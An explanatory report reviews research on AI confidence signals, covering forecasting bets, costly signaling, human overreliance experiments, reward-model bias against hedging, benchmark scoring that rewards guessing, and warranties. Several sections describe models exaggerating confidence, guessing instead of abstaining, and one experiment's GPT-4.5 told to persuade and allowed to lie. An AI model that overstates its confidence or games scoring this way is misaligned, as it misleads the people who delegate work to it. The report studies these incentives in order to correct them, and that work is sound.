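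At other odds, a large bet doesn't necessarily mean high confidence. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. For each match, each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to 100 virtual dollars. The researchers settled the bets at real bookmakers' odds.

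| Model | Correlation of stake with confidence | Bets | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.85 | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.53 | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.20 | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% |

The four models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, so they differed mainly in how they bet. Claude tended to stake more on outcomes it thought unlikely but underpriced, which can be sensible. If an underdog has a 30% chance of winning and a successful one-dollar bet pays back four dollars, the bet earns 20 cents on average. A one-dollar bet on a favourite with a 70% chance that pays back $1.35 loses about 5 cents on average. A good bettor would therefore back the underdog despite being much more confident that the favourite will win.

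Claude judged these opportunities poorly, and its bets against the market's favourite lost 24%. But one tournament can't establish which model bets best, especially as favourites won more often than their odds implied. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10%, almost the same as Grok's return. For a principal, it is more useful to know that the same stake can mean different things from different models. Even odds remove one source of confusion, because expected profit then rises with confidence.

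### When a signal is costly to fake

Betting seems more trustworthy than talk because a bettor can lose. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives a general condition for when such a signal works. Employers can't see how able an applicant is when hiring, or even soon afterwards, as Spence (1981) explains in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, so they rely on imperfect indicators such as education. Suppose a degree raises a worker's pay by 30, and the effort of earning it costs an able worker 20 and a less able one 40. Only able workers will then get a degree, so it identifies them even if the course teaches nothing useful. The signal works because it costs the less able worker more and the reward lies between the two costs.

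Claiming high confidence must therefore expose an unreliable AI agent to a larger expected loss than a reliable one. Saying "I'm confident" doesn't do this, because every agent can say it equally easily, but a bet with real consequences can. Suppose the coding agent collects its fee of 10 for each delegated feature but loses a stake of 50 if the feature fails. At a 90% chance of success, the expected loss is 5, so the job is worth taking. At a 50% chance, the expected loss is 25, which is more than the fee. The agent breaks even at 80%, which is also the engineer's threshold for delegating.

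Fictional coins don't have this effect. An agent with a 50% chance of success has no more reason to avoid staking 100,000 of them than one with a 90% chance, unless training rewarded the final balance or the principal stops using agents that lose their coins. Todasco acknowledges that the experiment did little to convince the models that the coins mattered. The stakes in both experiments were therefore another form of cheap talk, informative only to the extent that the models bet as if the coins mattered. If large bets won an agent more work and losing them had no consequences, training could teach it to bet heavily on everything.

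An agent that declines to answer loses its fee, so an agent that wants fees has little reason to feign doubt. Answering is a less credible sign of confidence, because an unreliable agent loses no more by answering than a reliable one unless someone penalises wrong answers. The abstention experiment had no such penalty, but the training reward that He and colleagues used meets Spence's condition, because it penalises wrong answers, which an unreliable model gives more often.

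Repeated sampling can indicate an agent's confidence without any reward or penalty, because the agent doesn't see its answers from other runs and so doesn't coordinate them. An agent that knows the answer will repeat it, whereas one that is guessing would have to make the same guess independently each time. Habits shared across runs can produce matching guesses by accident, as the preference for certain option positions did. Training could also produce them if a developer rewarded consistency, since a model can be consistent without being right. Ding suspects that ordinary post-training already concentrates a model's answers faster than it improves them, though the audit didn't test this.

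The engineer also has to make sure the runs are independent. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, or the vendor returns a stored reply to a repeated request, ten matching answers may give her no more information than one would.

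## Experiments on how people read an AI's confidence

In experiments, people take account of expressed doubt, but they mostly believe confident language until they learn that the answers were wrong. They seem less guarded than the principal assumed in cheap talk theory, who discounts confident language when the agent gains from being believed, as the fully rational user does in the model of Arghal and colleagues.

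### What an explanation tells its reader

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much readers can infer from a model's ordinary prose. They had 122 people read 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The readers never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o-mini, which answered trivia questions.

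The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that the readers' estimates matched the models' actual accuracy much less closely than the token probabilities did. On the multiple-choice questions, readers generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than the others.

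The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who assumes that a chatbot is usually right would overestimate it more on these questions than in everyday use. But the readers also saw many wrong answers, so they had plenty of chances to tell them from the right ones.

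In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that differed in wording and length. The model wrote that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words long, depending on the model, and the statements with no explanation were typically nine. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. They seem to have treated length as a sign of accuracy. If the engineer does the same, an agent can win her trust with a long justification for a broken feature.

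### Matching the words to the estimate

Wording strongly affected readers' confidence in the same experiment. Their confidence was lowest when the model wrote that it was "not sure" and highest when it wrote that it was "sure". But the researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's token probabilities, so readers could not use it to judge accuracy.

To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" when confidence was low. Both gaps narrowed in this subset. So some of the readers' poor judgement comes from explanations that omit information they would have used. This was a simulation, though, and no participant used a consistently honest model long enough to learn that they could trust its words.

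Better judgement of the answers didn't lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and 82% of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't raise their accuracy, because they had no better source of answers when the model was unsure. The engineer does have an alternative, since she can write the feature herself.

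*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) describes two preregistered experiments in which people made more accurate decisions when they saw well-calibrated uncertainty alongside an AI's predictions. Different ways of visualizing the uncertainty worked about equally well.

### Hedges and plain statements

Language models rarely express doubt unless asked, so a principal mostly reads plain statements. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested how 135 bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese respond to plain statements and to various expressions of certainty. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". The participant then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up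 the answer.

People tended to rely on answers with plain openings, such as "The answer is", even more than on answers with emphatic openings that expressed near certainty. An agent therefore doesn't have to claim high confidence for people to rely on it, because readers treat an answer that expresses no doubt as confident.

Participants relied on answers with emphatic openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. In a separate test of models on academic questions, Rathi and colleagues found that when GPT-4o used such language, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a person would rely on an emphatic answer that is wrong, about 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the two rates come from different questions. The models tested are also old, although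 people's reactions to a phrase probably change more slowly than a model's error rate.

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak. But the same bilingual participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers from overreliance. Hedging is common in Japanese, so a hedge may be weaker evidence of doubt, much as a report of high confidence means little if every agent sends one. This does not fully explain the result, because participants also relied more on emphatic answers in Japanese. A firm that tests its agent's wording only on English speakers could misjudge how its Japanese customers will respond.

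Rathi and colleagues describe these results as overreliance, but whether relying on an answer is a mistake depends on the stakes. If emphatic answers are right 89% of the time and an error does little harm, accepting them can be more sensible than looking everything up. The participants, however, knew neither the error rate nor the answer, so they were responding only to the phrase.

### Labels and percentages

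A developer can also display confidence separately from the model's prose, as Cognition does with Devin's colours. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested several such indicators on 5,151 American users of AI. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of five indicators or none. Four of the indicators signalled high or low confidence, and one of those four was a percentage, either 85% or 30%.

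On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 on average and answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. That difference is very small, given that an 85% answer, taken literally, is almost three times as likely to be right as a 30% one. The effect of marked confidence didn't differ significantly between the four formats. Whether an answer was right affected ratings about as little, although one of the wrong answers recommended watering a snake plant every day.

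Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. Among participants who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low one. Some of this difference may be because participants who saw the high-confidence indicator started with more trust.

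Warren and colleagues suggest that developers err on the side of showing low confidence, because people judge confident errors harshly. This would protect a chatbot's reputation, but a confidence indicator that is low most of the time can't help the engineer decide which requests to delegate.

The indicators may have had little effect because people disagree about what they mean. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. Two principals who see the same "85%" could therefore differ on whether to check the work.

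What people say they want also differs from what they report doing. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they reported checking an answer. The large experiment can't show how people would act, because it collected opinions about a screenshot, not decisions.

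An AI's displayed certainty can also affect how confident people are in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.5 to 5.7 when it was low. The type of explanation they received did not affect these ratings.

### Why confidence persuades

Earlier research on human advisers helps explain when confident language persuades people. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had people guess strangers' weights from photographs, with prizes for accuracy. After a first guess, each participant received an estimate from a fictional adviser and could revise the guess. The adviser was either confident (95% sure on average) or hesitant (30%), and either always right or always wrong. To give participants a good reason to listen,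 the researchers told them that advisers had seen better photographs.

Sah and colleagues measured persuasion as how far a participant moved from their first guess toward the adviser's estimate, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first guessed 150 pounds, heard 170 from the adviser and settled on 165 would score 0.75. In the second of their two studies, some of the 377 participants learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some never learned this, and some could pay to find out.

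| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by hesitant advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When accuracy information was free, participants followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones, and confidence had no clear effect. Without that information, they couldn't tell which advisers were accurate and followed the confident ones. Psychologists call treating confidence as a sign of accuracy the confidence heuristic. It is reasonable if advisers are usually more confident when they are right, but it fails if they are paid to be believed.

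Confidence can backfire when people see an adviser's errors, but in these studies it hurt only participants' ratings of the adviser. In the first study, which always provided feedback, advisers who were confident and wrong received an average credibility rating of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for those who were hesitant and wrong. Among accurate advisers, the confident ones were rated higher, at 4.00 compared with 3.67. But confidence had no significant effect on how far participants moved their guesses, whether the adviser was right or wrong.

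Ratings and behaviour also diverged when there was no feedback. Participants gave a confident adviser a credibility rating of 3.54 when they didn't know the adviser's record, and 4.41 when they had seen that the adviser was accurate. But they followed the two advisers about equally, with persuasion scores of 0.89 and 0.84 respectively. A vendor that asks customers how much they trust its agent may therefore learn little about how much they rely on it.

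### Learning from repeated use

An engineer who works with the same agent for months has more chances to learn how far to trust it than someone who judges a single answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from a short series of conversations. Students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer. The researchers told only some students the correct answer after each conversation.

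The table shows how often the model changed the student's mind in the fifth conversation. In the first two rows, the student had been unsure about the question. In the last two, the student had been sure and right, so the model was arguing for a wrong answer.

| Student's first answer | Feedback | Model had always been right | Right half of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
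| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Sure and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to its influence. With feedback, students trusted an inaccurate model less, but they still didn't ignore it. Even after seeing it make four errors in a row, unsure students adopted its answer 61% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

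Feedback also made students more likely to follow a reliable adviser when it was wrong. In 67% of cases, students who had seen the model be right four times gave up a correct answer they were sure of, compared with 38% of cases for students who had received no feedback. A single false claim can therefore do more damage when it comes from an agent with a good record, as the theory of reputation would suggest.

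Students without feedback again noticed a difference that they didn't act on. On a seven-point scale, they rated errors as more frequent for the model that had always been wrong (4.0) than for the one that had always been right (3.0), yet in the fifth conversation they followed both about equally. Feedback made students better at recognising errors but not at explaining them. Students who received it thought it about equally likely that the always-wrong model was mistaken (5.7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9).

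Knowledge of the subject can partly replace feedback. Students' first conversation with the model was about a question they had felt sure of. Those who disagreed with the model switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. Students were worse at resisting false claims when they had been unsure, which is when people most need advice.

Part of the model's influence came from its arguments. In the experiment with students who were sure of their correct answers, a conversation with the model changed their minds 42% of the time, while a one-line hint with no reasons did so 17% of the time. This fits the finding that longer explanations make readers more confident.

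The researchers told GPT-4.5 to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary assistant's mistakes. They also didn't vary the model's stated confidence, so the experiments are better evidence about whether people learn from an adviser's record than about how people read particular phrases.

### Whether people check

The engineer can get feedback by checking the agent's work, but confident language may discourage her from doing so. Sah and colleagues let participants buy information about their adviser's accuracy with one lottery ticket, half the most they could win on a photograph. Participants bought it only 22% of the time, averaging 1.58 purchases in five rounds with a hesitant adviser and 0.63 with a confident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it. An overconfident agent could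 therefore benefit both because people believe its claims and because they are less likely to discover that the claims are false. The Confidence Game leaves out the second benefit, because its user sees the outcome of every task she delegates.

More detailed information about uncertainty can have the same effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could search the web or open links before answering. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or text with uncertain words shaded red.

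People who saw the shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. A score for the whole answer or for each step didn't increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also checked less themselves, perhaps because the diagram looked like a check someone had already done. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

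These differences may not come from the level of detail alone. Villavicencio and colleagues used token probabilities for the words and the model's own stated scores for the steps and the whole answer, and they displayed each level differently. They defend this as reflecting how such systems work in practice, but a different diagram for the reasoning steps might not discourage checking.

A warning alone may not lead people to check what an AI tells them. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, and a small icon warning of possible errors wasn't enough to reduce their trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button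 to verify the information. Nearly half of those given the button clicked it, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Checking may also be a habit, shaped by what happens when people do or don't check. Doula and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, which treats the use of an AI adviser as a repeated game. In each round, the interface shows a recommendation with an uncertainty signal, the user accepts the recommendation or goes to the trouble of verifying it, and the consequences shape what the user does next time. Arghal and colleagues explain that whether the signal affects behaviour in this framework depends on the feedback and payoffs that the interface attaches to it.

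Suppose a broken feature costs the engineer 50 if she accepts it, and a check that catches every fault costs 10. She should check whenever the chance of failure is above 20%. If green features work 95% of the time and yellow ones 60%, she should accept the green ones and check the yellow ones. But if she rarely finds out which accepted features were broken, or someone else has to repair them, she has little reason to develop this habit, even if the colours are perfectly calibrated.

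In a pilot study with 180 participants, Doula and colleagues found that their mechanism increased verification and sharply reduced blind acceptance of wrong AI outputs. This is encouraging, but the mechanism combines uncertainty signals with consequences, so signals alone might not change people's habits. More checking can also use up what the engineer saves by delegating, unless she concentrates it on the doubtful features. The interface also has to supply the consequences, and a vendor paid for each accepted task has little incentive to build one that makes its customers check more.

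## Evidence from outcome records, benchmarks and markets

A record of past results depends less on the agent's wording than any other signal available to a principal. An engineer can note the agent's stated confidence for each feature she requests and later record whether the feature worked. She doesn't need access to the model, and the agent can't improve its record by sounding sure, but she does need many results.

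### How long a record has to be

Suppose the agent states 90% confidence and the engineer suspects that it really succeeds 80% of the time. She wants a test that rejects an accurate claim only 5% of the time and detects this exaggeration 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of tasks is

[1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 86,

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. She should doubt the claim if 71 or fewer of the 86 features work. If the true rate is 85%, she needs about 316 tasks, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Only requests that the agent rated at 90% count towards these totals.

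Shorter records are weak evidence. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of its first ten tasks right. But the engineer may have the easier question of whether the success rate is above her threshold of 80%. Fourteen successes in a row would be good evidence that it is, since an agent at exactly 80% has only a 4% chance of such a run. But even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only about an even chance of one.

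A long record can still mislead a principal. It covers only the requests she delegated, which she probably chose because they looked promising. The agent's overall completion rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If it completes 95% of small fixes and 60% of database migrations, and four fifths of her requests are small fixes, its overall rate will be 88%. Encouraged by this, she might start delegating as many migrations as fixes, and the rate on new requests would fall to 77.5% although the agent hadn't changed.

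The agent may well change too, because the vendor could replace the model before she has enough results. If the agent rates three requests a week at 90%, collecting 86 results takes more than six months. The old record is some guide to the new version, but she needs more results to know how good a guide it is. She could keep a set of old requests with reliable tests and run each new version on them. Developers do this on a much larger scale, so they have the records she lacks. Whether their models become better at admitting doubt depends on what the developers reward, and human ratings and benchmark scores are two major influences on that.

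### What raters reward

Developers train a reward model to predict which of two replies people will choose, then train a language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a bias against doubt in an early open reward model and its training data. The reward model scored plain openings to answers at 4.03 on average, emphatic openings at 0.82 and hedged openings at −1.86.

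The bias was much smaller in the underlying choices. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected replies and 4.47% of chosen ones, and emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. Raters tended to reject doubt but didn't favour emphatic certainty. Plain statements did best, and readers treat those as confident even without emphasis.

Raters may have rejected hedged replies partly because more of them were wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of models from 2023, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. The difference in accuracy can't explain the reward model's scores, because the openings it scored contained no answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that models hedged more often than they used emphatic language before tuning on human feedback, and did the opposite afterward.

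Newer evidence about raters is thin. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats that they often prefer confident answers, but relies on work from 2024. The evidence about how models write is more recent. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge was a weak warning of error, with an AUROC of 0.56. When questions left out whom or what they referred to, models first stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer. A coding agent with the same habit would pick one reading of a vague request and build it without comment.

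We would expect figures like these whether training discouraged hedging or models failed to notice their mistakes.

### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore gets a higher score on average by guessing than by declining to answer, even if its guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this helps to explain why models still make things up. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, and training a model to say "I don't know" usually lowers the model's score.

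The remedy is to subtract a penalty for each wrong answer. A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), which He and colleagues use in their training reward, makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. The penalty is 1 for a cutoff of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show the results with penalties applied.

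| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

The o4-mini model was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher even on accuracy, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

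Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals, both of which appeared in an earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The first is that benchmarks should state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain. The second is that the penalty should be added to the benchmarks developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate test of honesty.

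To show how the grading rule affects results, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing errors on four frontier models of early 2026. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42% under ordinary grading, but its score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 under grading with a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer that measured only accuracy would have rejected a method that made all four more reliable.

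Without the second answer, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

The argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much of the guessing the grading causes. A model that overestimates its chances of being right would guess too often under any scoring rule.

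### Stating the rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether small open models adjust to a stated threshold. The 12 versions tested had 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% reduced abstention by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should have increased it.

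The models were responding to the offer of a phrase, though someone who saw only the 91% might have concluded that they were being careful. Moon also told the models how likely an answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, so they didn't have to estimate that likelihood themselves. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

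The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold, so this failure may be confined to small models. The engineer can easily test her own agent by giving it the same requests with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It should decline more of them at 90%, and it should never accept a request at 90% that it declined at 50%. She could instead apply the threshold herself to a confidence score corrected against past results, which guarantees that a higher threshold never lets more answers through. Moon found that this could work well, but a correction based on one set of questions and tested on another did worse at a threshold of 75% than just offering the models the abstention phrase.

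### How far scoring had changed by 2026

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes the same criticism of four older benchmarks that remain common reference points.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis built its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025) on the same principle. Ravikumar notes that only three of the first 36 models scored above zero. By late 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67 out of 100, on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

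The same benchmark reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, came third at 8%. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining nearly all the others, so the rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

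The benchmark also counts for only 15% of the company's overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%. The other 85% comes from eight evaluations that mostly reward completed work. One of them gives an agent zero if it breaks something it was supposed to leave alone, but an agent that does nothing also gets zero because it completes no objectives.

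The 5% also doesn't correspond to any stated penalty. Its effect depends on how a model does on the rest of the questions. If a model gets 40% right and answers half of the others wrongly, the two weights together make answering worthwhile only when its confidence is above about 59%. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and, judging by its net score, about 12% wrong. At those levels, replacing an abstention with even a right answer would slightly lower the total, because wrong answers would then make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. This seems to be an accident of the formula, and a fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid it.

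### When advisers and AI systems compete

Competition may not deter vendors from selling agents that exaggerate, since it has had the opposite effect on human advisers. In a laboratory study, *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore found that advisers became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers. Customers tended to pick the more confident advisers, which gave the others a reason to sound surer too.

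The economist George Akerlof described a further danger in 1970, using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones (the "lemons") will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average value of the cars for sale drops and the price falls again.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to AI in an experiment with 330 people. Participants judged 30 cases, which were skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and earned 30 coins for each correct decision. They could decide each case themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, and participants weren't told how many.

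Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system. The score was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones (the "lemons"), so it worked like a claim of confidence that most bad agents cannot make. The chances in the table follow from these figures. Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% right on their own.

| Lemons among the ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a system with a high score is right | Gain from showing scores, in coins per ten cases |
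|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not significant) |

With six lemons, delegating is worthwhile only if participants can see the scores. With nine, even a system with a high score is usually a lemon, so participants should have worked alone. Showing the scores helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they delegated. Across both groups, participants delegated 60% of cases with three lemons and still delegated 33% with nine.

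Feedback after every case taught them little about the number of lemons, even though they had enough data. By the formula used for the engineer's record, about eight delegated cases are enough to tell a market with three lemons from one with nine. The engineer may therefore need to keep a written tally, because a general impression of the results can be badly wrong even when the results are clear.

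The last group faced nine lemons but saw a second score that identified the good system with certainty. They earned 91 more coins per ten cases than those who saw only names, or about three extra correct decisions. Yet they delegated only 58% of cases to a system that was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this.

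The experiment doesn't test Akerlof's spiral, because prices were fixed and no seller could leave, but it does show how the spiral could begin. A decision from a random system is worth about 20 coins with three lemons in the market and 13.5 with six. If a good system cost 15 coins to run, its seller would stay in the market with three lemons and leave the one with six. Participants also met a new set of systems in every round, so no seller could build a reputation.

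### Putting money or a second source behind a claim

A vendor can back its agent's confidence with money, but some ways of doing so reveal very little about the agent's chance of success, *p*. If the vendor charges the engineer 12.50 for each feature that works and nothing otherwise, she gets 87.5*p* on average by delegating. That beats the 70 she gets by doing the work herself only if *p* is above 0.8, as before. The vendor earns 12.5*p* on average, so it gains whenever its agent persuades her to delegate, however small *p* is. Refunding the fee for failures has the same weakness. Either arrangement discourages the vendor from taking hopeless jobs only to the extent that attempting them costs it money. If each attempt uses computing worth 5, the vendor breaks even at *p* = 0.4, far below the engineer's threshold of 0.8.

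A warranty that covers her loss is more informative. If she pays the usual fee of 10 and receives 80 when a feature fails, she ends up with at least the 70 she would have had anyway. The vendor then makes money only on jobs with a success chance above 87.5%. The warranty meets Spence's condition for a credible signal because it costs a vendor more if its agent is unreliable.

But the vendor has to be free to refuse each job or price it separately. If it offers one warranty on everything and its agent succeeds 95% of the time overall, it makes an average profit of 6 per job and can ignore the few requests with an even chance of failing. The warranty is then evidence of the agent's overall reliability, but not of its chance of succeeding at today's request. Full compensation also removes the engineer's reason to describe her requests carefully.

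An insurer can provide the cover instead. If it charges 12 to pay out 80 after a failure, it must believe the chance of failure is below 15%, or it would expect to lose money. The premium is in effect a probability estimate from a firm that loses money if it is too optimistic. But the insurer needs results to estimate the failure rate, and it faces the same shortage of them whenever the vendor releases a new version. It will also lose money if customers insure only the requests they privately consider doubtful.

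Independent inspectors can vouch for quality without insuring customers against poor quality. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that public hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the better restaurants. Published ratings of health-care providers also changed behaviour, but led some providers to select less risky patients. If an AI agent's success rate were public, its vendor might likewise have the agent turn down hard requests.

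The engineer can also buy a second opinion on a single request, ideally from a firm that earns the same whether or not she delegates. Suppose the agent claims a 90% chance of success but succeeds on 70% of such requests, which is below her threshold. A second model approves 90% of the requests the agent would get right and 40% of those it would get wrong. After an approval, the chance of success is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.12), or 84%, and she should delegate. If the second model tends to misread requests in the same way as the agent, it may approve 70% of the bad ones. An approval then raises the chance only to 75%, and she should still write the feature herself.
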